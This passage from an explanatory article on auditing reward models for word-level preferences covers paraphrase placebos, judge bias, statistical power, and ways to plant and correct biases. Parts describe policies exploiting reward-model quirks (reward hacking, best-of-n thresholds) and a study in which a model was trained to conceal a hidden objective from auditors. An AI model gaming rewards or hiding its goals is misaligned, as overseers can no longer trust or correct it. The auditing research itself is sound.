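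Reward models and AI judges are likely to share preferences, because the same few model families write many of the responses in preference data and often label them too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' scores depend partly on how closely a text resembles the output of particular language models. This resemblance explained about 1% of the variation in rankings on average, but between 4% and 16% for some individual models. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which AI judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. An audit of "I think" that relied on such a judge could approve a penalty that users don't want. In data from Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo also preferred formal language more strongly than either human group did, with a strength of 0.17.

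Telling the judge to avoid a trait may not stop the reward model from rewarding it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma chose between responses using written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those choices still rewarded sycophancy.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges are less biased but still biased, and that judges in a jury tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. In juries of one MiniMax model, the correlation between errors was about 0.7. The standard formula for the effective number of independent votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. By this formula, nine MiniMax judges are equivalent to 9 / 6.6, or about 1.4, independent ones. For juries of Qwen3 models, with correlations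 of around 0.95, nine judges are equivalent to barely more than one. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent.

A second judge can still help if it lacks the bias in question. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model factual questions in which the user hinted at a preferred answer, then had another model review its reasoning. Qwen alone was right 65.5% of the time. Accuracy was essentially unchanged with GPT-4o as the reviewer (64.0%) but rose to 89.0% with GLM-5. Yet GPT-4o was the best reviewer for three other biases. A judge's record on one bias is therefore a poor guide to its record on another, and a judge that is reliable on flattery may still misjudge responses that use "delve".

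*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) objects that human labels are also noisy and biased, and that judges trained on them inherit these faults. The agreement figures for length and sycophancy support this. But noise is a reason to collect more human judgements, and an AI judge can be consistent and still be wrong.

The practical compromise is to check the judge against people, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends for tests with known answers. For each phrase, the auditor collects human verdicts on a random sample of the pairs and compares how often people prefer the phrase with how often the judge does. With 100 pairs, the human rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is small enough to detect a judge that prefers a phrase 80% of the time when people are evenly split, but too large to distinguish 55% from 50%. Making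 that distinction would take about 1,000 pairs, which would reduce the margin to three points.

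## When a score difference is not caused by the word

It makes sense to ask whether a reward model's preference about "delve" is an error only if the word itself affects the score. Suppose an auditor replaces "delve into" with "examine" and the score rises. The edit replaced a rare word with a more common one, shortened the response by a word, and changed the sentence's register and rhythm. Any of these changes could have raised the score, and a single pair can't show which ones did.

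A word's rarity could plausibly explain a score difference, since Christian and colleagues found that most reward models prefer common words. That preference may come from the language models that reward models are built on.

Trying several substitutes helps narrow down the cause. Suppose "delve into" scores 0.30 below "examine" and 0.28 below "investigate", but only 0.05 below "look into" and 0.02 above "dig into". This pattern suggests a preference for formal one-word verbs, though an auditor who looked only at the average gap of 0.15 might report a preference against "delve". If "delve into" had scored about 0.15 below all four, "delve" would be the more likely cause. The auditor can also make a similar swap elsewhere in the response, such as replacing "ponder" with "consider". If that raises the score just as much, the reward model probably favours common words in general.

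### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how easily such an edit can mislead. They took 919 medical exam questions whose answers should not depend on the patient's gender and swapped every gendered word. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time, which looks like gender bias. But when they left the gender alone and had GPT-5.2 reword part of one sentence in each question, the model still changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, so gender did seem to have a small effect of its own on that model (p = 0.038).

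The paraphrase works like a placebo in a drug trial. It shows how much the answers change when an edit alters the text but not the thing under test. For a fair comparison, the paraphrase has to change about as much text as the real edit. A small Llama model changed 6% of its answers to one question when GPT-5.2 reworded 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, and 14% when GPT-5.2 reworded 60%. So for each prompt, Yang and colleagues measured the share of tokens that the real edit changed and gave the paraphraser up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of it. If none did, they generally kept the closest attempt that changed less text than the real edit.

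They then ran a paired test. For prompt i:

Δᵢ = (distance the real edit moved the answer) − (distance the paraphrase moved it)

The distance measures how much the model's probabilities for the possible answers change after an edit. A one-sided t-test checks whether the average Δ is above zero. Resampling the prompts replaces the t-test for measures that exist only for the whole set, such as the share of changed answers.

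This method was used to re-analyse MedPerturb, a study that had reported that language models giving medical advice were sensitive to the patient's gender and style of writing. The re-analysis used 100 patient descriptions and ran 120 tests, one for each combination of three yes-or-no treatment questions, four kinds of edit, two Llama models and five measures of change. Only five tests were significant after a Bonferroni correction, and all five involved the smaller model and "colorful" language, meaning exclamations and words like "really". Swapping or removing the patient's gender had no effect distinguishable from that of paraphrasing.

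The measured effect depends heavily on the choice of placebo. On one question, colourful language changed the smaller model's answers 17 percentage points more often than the matched paraphrase did. The excess was 26 points when the placebo was instead one irrelevant sentence added to every description. That sentence was usually a much smaller edit, so the comparison overstated the effect of colourful language. Even the matched paraphrases often changed too little to match the heaviest edits, which makes the five significant results slightly less secure.

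A test this strict might miss every effect, so Yang and colleagues tried it on one that had to exist. When they asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers. They also found a much subtler effect in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered a Qwen model's log-odds of answering "professor" by about 0.5, and the direction was consistent enough to leave no doubt about the effect. But the log-odds varied so widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, that the swap changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

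Most of Yang and colleagues' other tests ignored direction, which may have hidden real effects. In a benchmark of 70 decisions about people, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes they tried had an effect distinguishable from paraphrasing. If the description raised the log-odds by one every time, while half the paraphrases raised them by one and the other half lowered them by one, a test that measures only the size of the change would find no difference, even though only the description consistently favours one group. Yang and colleagues say that a null result means an effect was indistinguishable from paraphrasing, not necessarily absent, and that their medical datasets were small.

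### A placebo for a reward model

All of these experiments concern language models answering edited prompts, so extending the method to reward models that score edited responses is an inference. It is a reasonable one because *reWordBench* (2025) found that reward models can also react to rewording that preserves meaning.

Audits of reward models may need a paraphrase control even more than audits of language models do. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an auditor can check whether an edit changes the answers more than repeating the prompt does. In the MedPerturb data, 14 of 24 effects passed that test, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. A reward model's scores have no such random variation to compare with, so almost any edit will change the score, and that change alone is weak evidence about its cause.

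Here are the eight score differences that gave a mean of 0.25 and a t of 2.5 when the auditor added a phrase. Suppose that the phrase was "Hope this helps!" and that the auditor also scored each original response with a placebo closing, "Good luck with it!" The placebo figures are invented too:

| Change in score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
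| Phrase added | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Placebo added | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Phrase minus placebo | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Only 0.05 of the 0.25 can be attributed to the phrase itself. Its standard error is 0.042, so t is 1.2 and p is about 0.28. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15, so the phrase may still have an effect of its own, but the eight responses don't establish one. The standard error is less than half the 0.098 found without the placebo, because responses that gain from one closing tend to gain from the other. The differences are signed, so a placebo that raised and lowered scores at random would not cancel a consistent bonus.

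The placebo also determines what the remaining 0.05 means. "Good luck with it!" is friendly and ends in an exclamation mark, so subtracting its effect removes any reward for those features. A flat closing like "That is the method." would remove only the reward for having another sentence. If the flat closing adds 0.05, a rough breakdown of the 0.25 is 0.05 for the extra sentence, 0.15 for the friendly tone and punctuation, and 0.05 for the exact words. The reward model can also score a particular placebo phrase unusually high or low, so averaging over several placebos is safer.

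An audit needs a placebo even when it has many pairs, because the effects of off-target changes don't necessarily average out. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, slang and missing punctuation to 3,822 short texts. They paired each text with a question that invited a stereotype and asked language models whether the text supported one of two people as the answer, or neither. At realistic levels of noise, the least stable judge changed up to 12% of its verdicts and the most stable under 2%. Judges were far more likely to switch from choosing neither person to choosing one than the reverse, in the extreme case by 120 to one. If a reward model reacts to clumsy edits in a similarly lopsided way, adding pairs will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the error those edits cause.

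### Text that nobody would write

Inserting a word can produce a sentence that is grammatical but odd. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) filled templates with words for racial groups, giving sentences such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons", and had language models label the sentiment. In one of their three sets of templates, most models mislabelled text about White people as negative more often than text about the average group. Several models showed a similar but usually smaller pattern for text about African Americans.

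Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are prejudiced against White people. They suggest that the models were reacting to unusual phrasing, because English writers often mention race only when the person isn't white, which makes "White cartoonist" an unusual phrase. They didn't test this explanation directly. If they are right, a low score for an inserted group word such as "White" or "Black" in a reward model audit might partly reflect how rarely people write such sentences.

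An equally unexpected adjective, as in "a left-handed cartoonist", can serve as a placebo. Testing both insertions and removals of the word also helps. If the word itself has no effect but awkward insertion lowers the score by 0.2, the word will appear to lower scores by that amount. Removing it from responses where the policy used it naturally will show no effect, provided the remaining text reads well. A gap between the two estimates doesn't prove that the editing was awkward, because the word may suit some responses better than others. Somebody has to read a sample of the pairs to find out which explanation is right.

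### Rewriters that improve the prose

Editing in both directions also helps correct for the unrequested tidying that Reber and colleagues observed. Suppose a phrase raises the score by 0.05 and the tidying raises it by 0.20. The phrase's estimated effect is then 0.25 when the rewriter adds it and 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 when the rewriter removes it. The two estimates average to the correct value, 0.05, as long as the phrase and the tidying each have the same effect in both sets of responses. Rewriting each response twice addresses the same problem for each response individually.

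Using several rewriters exposes the quirks of any single one, which can be large. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026), one model changed 2% of the tokens and another changed 37% when asked to polish messages while preserving their tone. An auditor who didn't measure edit size might treat the two models as equivalent.

Different rewriters share some habits. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave 86 student essays from 2021 to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models all shifted the essays' meaning in much the same direction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. Asking for minimal edits or grammar corrections did not prevent the shift. When asked to correct grammar, one model reversed a student's claim that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent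 cons", writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

A placebo edit by the same rewriter, with the same instructions except for the feature to change, is a better control than agreement among rewriters. The rewriter's usual tidying then affects both versions, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of its effect. People can also make the edits. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) reports that human editors tend to make self-contained changes that preserve meaning, while language models scatter changes through a text and often alter its meaning. Human editing is slow for thousands of pairs but practical for the few phrases that matter most.

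### Edits that change the meaning

Changing "roughly 1.5%" to "exactly 1.5%" replaces one word but also makes the claim stronger, so a lower score might be correct. Auditors often ask a language model to screen out such edits, but this screening is least reliable for the most important cases.

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change in meaning in each of 80 passages and asked four language models to judge whether the original meaning had survived. In some cases the rest of the passage was untouched, and in others a rewriter had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The judges were 23 to 60 percentage points more likely to approve the altered passage when the rest had been reworded. One judge approved a passage even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". The rewriter may have introduced errors of its own, since 20 of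 24 rewrites in a later check showed a possible further change in meaning, but those errors should have made approval less likely.

Telling the judges to check specific things, such as certainty, frequency and cause, cut false approvals by 24 to 76 points. Three of the four judges then approved at most one altered passage each, but the fourth still approved 19 of 80. Kaliutau didn't test how often the checklist would lead judges to reject a good paraphrase.

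A sensible minimum for a reward-model audit is to apply a checklist to every pair and have a person read a sample. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) did something similar for 400 paraphrased responses. A human reading of 40 found one invalid response (2.5%), from a prompt with only one correct answer, and GPT-5 mini flagged nine of the 400 (2.25%). The two rates are close, but one failure in 40 is compatible with a true rate as high as 13%, and these texts were heavily reworded, the kind on which Kaliutau's judges missed most.

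Placebo edits need the same checks. If a placebo accidentally changes the meaning, the score will legitimately change too, and a real preference for the tested phrase may be hard to detect by comparison.

### Why failing to beat a placebo is not reassuring

The policy gets the whole 0.25 for adding "Hope this helps!", whatever the reason for the score difference. The difference therefore still matters for training, even though a developer might conclude from the eight responses that the reward model has no real preference for the phrase.

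Suppose that 0.5% of the policy's responses end with "Hope this helps!", another 0.5% end with "Good luck with it!", and the closings are otherwise unrelated to reward. With bonuses of 0.25 and 0.20 and a β of 0.05, the formula for the ideal policy puts the first phrase at the end of 37% of responses and the second at the end of 14%. If the first phrase had earned only the 0.05 difference between the bonuses and the second had earned nothing, the first would have reached 1.3%. The difference from the placebo helps to predict which closing will be more common, but the full bonus determines how common such closings become.

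This doesn't apply when the placebo's effect comes from the editing process. If the other 0.20 is there because the rewriter also tidied the text, a policy that only adds the phrase won't get it. An auditor should therefore report both the raw difference and the difference from the placebo, and say what the placebo probably measured.

Training can exploit a reward model's sensitivity to wording even when that sensitivity has no consistent direction. Suppose the scores of paraphrases of the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.2, and no particular word is responsible for the differences. If the policy writes 16 versions, the highest-scoring one will be about 0.35 above the average (1.77 standard deviations, for normally distributed scores), and training will favour it although it is no better. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that a deliberate search can find paraphrases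 that reverse a reward model's choice between two answers. Some of the published paraphrases change more than wording, including one that opens a reply about heavy drinking with "Wow", so part of the lost score may be deserved. But training is also a search for high scores, and it isn't limited to faithful paraphrases.

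## What a clean audit can miss

An audit is clean when the auditor can't distinguish any tested phrase's effect from zero. A pet phrase may still spread when the developer trains a policy against the reward model. This can happen in several ways, and the auditor has at least a partial remedy for most of them.

### Phrases that nobody tested

An auditor can measure only the phrases on the list. Wang and colleagues tested how well the language model that starts their search could suggest items for such a list. They gave a reward model an artificial preference for one of three features that a program can recognise: an affirmative opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, or lists. They added random noise to the scores to represent everything else that affects them, then counted how often the language model suggested the preferred feature.

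Detection worked best when a good share of the responses had the feature and a good share lacked it. That makes sense, because the language model has little to compare when nearly all or nearly none of the responses have the feature. But each detection rate comes from only ten trials, so seven successes would be compatible with a true rate from 40% to 89%.

The language model also suggested affirmative openings when noise almost hid the planted preference. Wang and colleagues infer that the language model wasn't relying only on the differences between high-scoring and low-scoring responses. It may have suggested these openings because chatbots are known to often begin with "Sure". A search that works this way will be less useful for finding habits that aren't already known, such as mentioning goblins.

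Larger samples are more likely to include rare phrases. A phrase that ends 0.5% of responses has a 39% chance of appearing at least once among 100 responses, and a 95% chance among 600. One appearance is far too few to compare scores, but it is enough to add the phrase to the list for testing with matched pairs.

### Effects that cancel out

Suppose a phrase adds 0.8 to the score on half of all prompts and subtracts 0.8 on the other half, so its average effect is zero. With β at 0.05, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the phrase's odds by exp(16), or nearly nine million, on the first half and divides them by the same number on the second. A phrase that began in 0.5% of responses would end up in about half of all responses.

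This is the reward-model version of non-uniform DIF, with the kind of prompt in place of the student's ability. Wang and colleagues found a milder case in Skywork-V2-8B. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, the reward model preferred only bold type out of seven formatting features. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly preferred lists. An average can hide an effect even when the effect doesn't reverse direction between kinds of prompt. If how-to questions make up 5% of the prompts and a feature adds one point there and nothing elsewhere, the average effect is 0.05.

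Averaging over different phrases has the same drawback. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added several kinds of supposedly favourable cues to texts that AI judges scored. For one Llama judge, the average effect was small, but one kind of cue raised scores strongly and two lowered them.

One warning sign is a large gap between the average effect and the average absolute effect. *An Examination of Racial Bias in Scoring the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* uses this comparison for items in a diagnostic test. In the example above, the two figures are 0 and 0.8. Some gap is normal because score differences always vary somewhat between responses, so the auditor still has to find out whether the variation follows a pattern.

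Penfield (2003), in *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, combined the Mantel–Haenszel test for exam questions with a second test, which checks whether the odds ratio changes steadily with ability. An auditor can likewise test the overall mean and then test whether the means differ between kinds of prompt. With 200 pairs of each kind and a standard deviation of 1 within each, the standard error of the difference between the two means is 0.1, so the difference of 1.6 in the example would be unmistakable.

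The hard part is deciding how to group the prompts. Topic and the quality of the original answer are obvious choices. The auditor should choose the groups before looking at the results.

### Words in the prompt

A single word in the prompt can also change what the reward model prefers. Researchers often cite Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) on this. Their paper, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, describes its subject as variations in the user's query, but they actually put sentences such as "I am a woman." at the front of the response. A reward model they had trained on legal advice from Reddit preferred a response with that sentence to the same response without it 98.8% of the time. When they added the sentence only to the worse of two responses, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, from 79%.

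The direction of the preference depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit advice tended to choose responses with the added sentences, while those trained on Anthropic's preference data, in which AI models wrote the responses, tended to choose responses without them. These reward models read both responses together before choosing, which makes a single difference easier to detect. A reward model that scores one response at a time might be less sensitive to it.

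In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was black or white, or female or male, and selected those where this difference should not affect the answer. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a Skywork reward model scored each response under both versions. To keep the text identical, they used only responses that didn't mention race or gender. The same response scored about 0.24 higher, on average, when the prompt said "white" or "male".

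The average shift of 0.24 does no harm in the kind of training they used, because the policy's responses to a prompt are compared only with each other, and a bonus that all of them receive cancels out. But the size of the shift depended on which prompt the response was written for. Responses written for the "white" prompts scored 0.33 higher under the "white" version than under the "black" one, while those written for the "black" prompts scored only 0.15 higher. Half the difference, 0.09, is in effect a bonus for tailoring the answer to the race in the prompt. The bonus for tailoring to gender was 0.15. These bonuses differ between responses to the same prompt, so training can reinforce the tailoring.

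An auditor can look for a similar dependence in a lexical preference by scoring each matched pair under two versions of the prompt. If "Hope this helps!" adds 0.30 to the score when the user mentions being a woman and 0.10 when the user mentions being a man, 0.20 of the phrase's effect depends on that one word. An audit that used only prompts without such details would miss this difference.

### Combinations, repetition and position

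Most matched pairs add one phrase in one place. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models, points out that changing one factor at a time cannot reveal interactions between factors. It therefore also examines all 24 combinations of task, perspective, role and sentiment, and finds that the largest two-way interaction is between task and sentiment.

A lexical audit that tests phrases separately can miss an interaction between them. Suppose that opening with "Great question!" adds 0.05 to the reward, closing with "Hope this helps!" adds 0.05, and doing both adds 0.50. The interaction is 0.50 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.40, but the auditor would see only two negligible effects. These numbers are invented, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports something similar for broader features. Length, sentiment and politeness each had only a weak effect, though their combined influence could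 amplify bias. Bao, Dayton and Hendrickson describe the same issue in testing, where differential item functioning (DIF) can build up or cancel out across a group of questions about a single passage.

Measuring the interaction between two phrases takes four versions of each response: neither phrase, each phrase alone, and both. Twenty phrases form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible trios, so testing them all requires scoring many versions. A smaller first step is to insert three randomly chosen phrases into each of 2,000 responses. Each pair will then occur about 32 times, which is enough to notice a large interaction that the auditor can then test with all four versions. The auditor can also search only the promising combinations, as ETS did with essay-scoring tricks.

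Repetition matters because a policy can use a word any number of times. If one use of "nuanced" adds 0.03 to the score, ten uses might add 0.3, add only 0.03, or lower the score. With β at 0.05, a gain of 0.03 multiplies the odds by 1.8, and a gain of 0.3 multiplies them by about 400. The auditor can measure the effect of repetition by scoring versions with zero, one, two, four and eight uses. To test whether position matters, the auditor can insert the phrase at a random suitable point, record where it went, and compare the effects at the beginning, middle and end.

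### Effects too small to detect

An audit with 400 matched pairs can miss a small lexical preference. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 1, their mean has a standard error of 1/√400, or 0.05. The estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84) from zero, or 0.14. The audit would miss a smaller effect more than 20% of the time.

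Under the formula for the ideal policy, with β at 0.05, an effect of 0.14 multiplies a word's odds by exp(2.8), or about 16. The audit would miss an effect of this size one time in five. It would miss an effect half as large 71% of the time, and that effect would still multiply the odds by four. Correcting for the number of phrases makes things worse. The table uses the Bonferroni correction and a word that starts in 0.5% of responses:

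| Pairs per phrase | Phrases tested | Effect detected 80% of the time | Multiplies odds by | Final rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 1 | 0.14 | 16 | 7.6% |
| 400 | 20 | 0.19 | 48 | 19% |
| 2,500 | 20 | 0.08 | 4.7 | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.04 | 2.2 | 1.1% |

Testing ten thousand pairs per phrase is feasible when a program makes the edits, since scoring a response takes little compute. It is much less feasible when a language model has to rewrite every response and a person has to check a sample.

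Auditors can at least report a confidence interval instead of "no effect". If the estimate from 400 pairs is 0.02, the 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.12, and an effect at the upper end would make the odds nearly 11 times as high. A developer can decide whether that possibility is acceptable, but couldn't if the report said only "not significant".

Some developers use a much weaker penalty. Demir and colleagues trained with β at 0.001, after rescaling the rewards for each prompt to have a standard deviation of 1. With these settings, a bonus of 0.0007 standard deviations would eventually double a word's odds, and no practical audit could rule out an effect that small. The length of training is then the main limit on how far the word spreads.

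### Text the policy hasn't written yet

Auditors usually sample responses from the policy before training, but training changes what the policy writes. Demir and colleagues show how far a preference can grow during training. They took the responses written for each of two versions of a prompt, swapped race or gender words where necessary, and scored both sets under the same prompt. Before training, the two sets scored almost the same. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the responses written for the group in the prompt scored clearly higher. Even with the best of the four countermeasures they tried, the gaps were between 0.41 and 0.97. The tailoring bonuses of 0.09 and 0.15 measure much the same gap before training, so an auditor who looked only at the starting policy would have found a small effect and might have ignored it.

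The results may also not carry over from one policy to another. *One Bias After Another* recommends considering a reward model and a policy together, because some reward models favour the style of particular language models.

The straightforward remedy is to repeat the audit during training, using fresh responses from the current policy. The auditor should retest the original phrases and add any words that have become noticeably more common. This comes too late to prevent the initial rise in their use, but it may be early enough to stop training before the habit becomes widespread.

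An auditor can also get a preview without any training. In *best-of-n* selection, the auditor samples n responses to each prompt from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The auditor then compares how often each word appears in the selected responses and in all the responses. Repeating this with n at 2, 4, 8 and 16 shows which words become steadily more common as the selection gets stricter.

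Best-of-n is a mild form of optimisation. If a word adds a tenth of a standard deviation to normally distributed scores, choosing the best of 16 responses raises its frequency from 5% to about 5.8%, so detecting the rise takes thousands of prompts. A much larger n would amplify the effect, but it would also change the kind of text selected. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the quality of the selected responses first rises with n and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point a hacking threshold. Words that dominate only beyond that point may never matter to a developer who stops training early.

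Selection is also limited to what the current policy already writes. A phrase that the policy starts using only after several rounds of training will not appear among the winners, so the preview doesn't replace a later audit.

### Habits that spread without a preference for the word

A word can also become more common without earning any bonus of its own, as "nuanced" did in the example of thorough and brief answers. Matched pairs will then correctly show no effect, but a developer who takes that to mean the word won't spread will be mistaken.

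Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrate this with a language model deliberately trained to use a particular word more in its better answers. Four independent reward models all scored matched text higher without the word. The word still became more common under best-of-n selection, because the answers that contained it were better in other ways. In a separate test where the word had no connection with quality, it did not spread. The link between the word and quality was artificial, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such strong links arise in normal training, though weaker ones surely do.

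Best-of-n selection finds habits that matched pairs miss, and matched pairs can then help explain them. If a word is more common among the selected responses, the auditor can remove it from those responses and score them again. If the scores fall, the reward model prefers the word. If they stay the same, the word is spreading because it appears alongside something else the model prefers, and changing how the model treats the word won't stop it.

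Neither method can detect a habit that spreads through reused fine-tuning data, as "goblin" partly did, because the reward model isn't involved at that stage. The auditor has to examine the fine-tuning data or the policy. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) offers a quick way to examine the policy. The method runs versions of a language model from before and after a stage of training on about 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions in each text, it finds the 100 tokens whose scores as the next token have risen most. The tokens that appear most often in these lists are the ones that training has promoted, whatever the reason. The method needs both versions of the model, and it works with single tokens, so "Hope this helps!" might show up only as "Hope".

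### Planting preferences to test the audit

Researchers can measure how much an audit misses by giving a reward model preferences that the auditor doesn't know about and counting how many the auditor finds. Researchers who study tests do the equivalent with simulated data. *Identification of items that show nonuniform DIF* compared three methods of detecting differential item functioning (DIF) under 384 simulated conditions, varying the sample size, the size of the DIF and the difference in ability between the groups.

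The easiest way to plant a preference is to leave the reward model unchanged and have a program adjust its score whenever a response contains the chosen feature, as Wang and colleagues did. A more realistic way is to train the reward model on a few pairs that favour the feature, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold type and lists. The planted set should include difficult cases, because otherwise the test will measure only how well the audit finds easy ones. Difficult cases include a phrase that raises the score only in how-to answers, two phrases that raise it only when they appear together, and a word that the policy rarely uses.

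If the auditor finds 14 of 20 planted preferences, the detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. The misses are more useful than the rate because they can show what to change. For example, an auditor who finds every simple preference but none of those limited to how-to prompts knows to divide the prompts by type next time.

The best-known published set has 52 biases. Marks and colleagues created it in 2025 for a game in which teams of researchers tried to uncover a language model's hidden objective. According to Kocher and colleagues, Marks and colleagues trained the model to believe, falsely, that reward models have these biases, then trained it to conceal them. For example, reward models supposedly give higher ratings to recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate, and prefer Spanish responses that include a word for a colour. Some teams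 failed to uncover the objective, even after tens of hours of work.

The biases exist only in a language model's beliefs, and no reward model in the game has them, so an auditor can't run matched pairs on this set as it stands. But the list is a good source of preferences to plant in a real reward model, because many of them apply only to one subject or language. An audit that used general questions in English could not find the one about Spanish.

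Kocher and colleagues tried their method on an open copy of the model and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases in a single pass. This count is generous. The token "Kotlin" (a programming language), for example, counts as related to the belief that reward models penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code, but an auditor would learn from it only where to look. The results also depended on the choice of texts, and the colour words appeared when they used Spanish or multilingual texts.

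A detection rate measured on planted preferences probably overstates the share of natural ones an audit would find. Whoever plants a preference has to think of it first, and an auditor with similar experience is likely to think of it too. Planted preferences also tend to be more consistent. A program that adds 0.3 to the score for a phrase does so every time, whereas a preference that a reward model learned from human choices may depend on the topic, the tone and the rest of the sentence.

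## Correcting a reward model and auditing it again

Suppose an audit has confirmed that a reward model scores answers too highly when they contain "Hope this helps!", and policy training hasn't started. The quickest repair is a program that subtracts the measured bonus whenever the phrase appears. This works for an exact phrase, but the measured bonus is an average. If the phrase raises the scores of how-to answers by 0.4 and lowers all other scores by 0.1, no single deduction is right for both.

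A developer can also remove the source of the preference, as OpenAI did with the reward signal that favoured goblins. That signal was separate from the other rewards, whereas a single reward model has no such part to remove. Another option is to delete the preference pairs in which only one response contains the phrase, then retrain the reward model. This removes the examples that produced the preference, but a preference inherited from the underlying language model could persist, and the remaining data would contain little evidence against it. Discarding the policy's responses that contain the phrase, much as ETS's detector flags BABEL essays, does not change the reward model's scores.

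Most published methods for correcting a reward model either retrain it on edited pairs or change its internal calculations. Researchers have tested these methods mainly on broad features such as jargon and length, so there is little direct evidence that they work on single words.

### Retraining on edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues used *counterfactual data augmentation*, which means adding edited examples to the training data. They took pairs in which neither response had a certain feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. The chosen response was still labeled as the better one. They then trained the four reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes with 250 ordinary examples mixed in. This is roughly the reverse of how Zhang and colleagues planted a preference for bold type.

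Miscalibration, the rate at which the reward models contradicted the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The results varied a lot by feature (all figures are in percentage points):

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
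| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models started at or slightly below the human rate, so training against these features probably moved them away from it. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, also worked fairly well. The skew towards jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human 20.9%, while the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

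He and colleagues had GPT-4o write six suspected biases, including polished language and assertive wording, into rejected responses, then retrained three reward models on these pairs. Because further training of any kind can change a reward model, they also retrained the models separately on the same number of ordinary pairs. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial tricks, the targeted pairs raised FsfairX's accuracy from 70.2% to 77.8%, but ordinary pairs raised it to 74.8%, so about 60% of the gain didn't depend on the targeting. The targeting mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 62.6% to 65.1% with ordinary pairs and to 70.4% with targeted ones.

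In RewardHackBench's style category, presumably the one closest to wording, the targeted pairs did no better than ordinary pairs for any of the three reward models. This result is discouraging for using targeted pairs to correct a preference for particular words, though none of the six biases was a preference for one exact phrase.

### Training for equal scores

In both of these methods, the unwanted feature appears only in the losing response of each edited pair. Training therefore teaches the reward model to penalise the feature, when the aim may be to ignore it. If people are indifferent to a phrase, a better lesson is that the versions with and without it are tied. With d for the score difference between them, the loss for a tie is

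loss = −½ · [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

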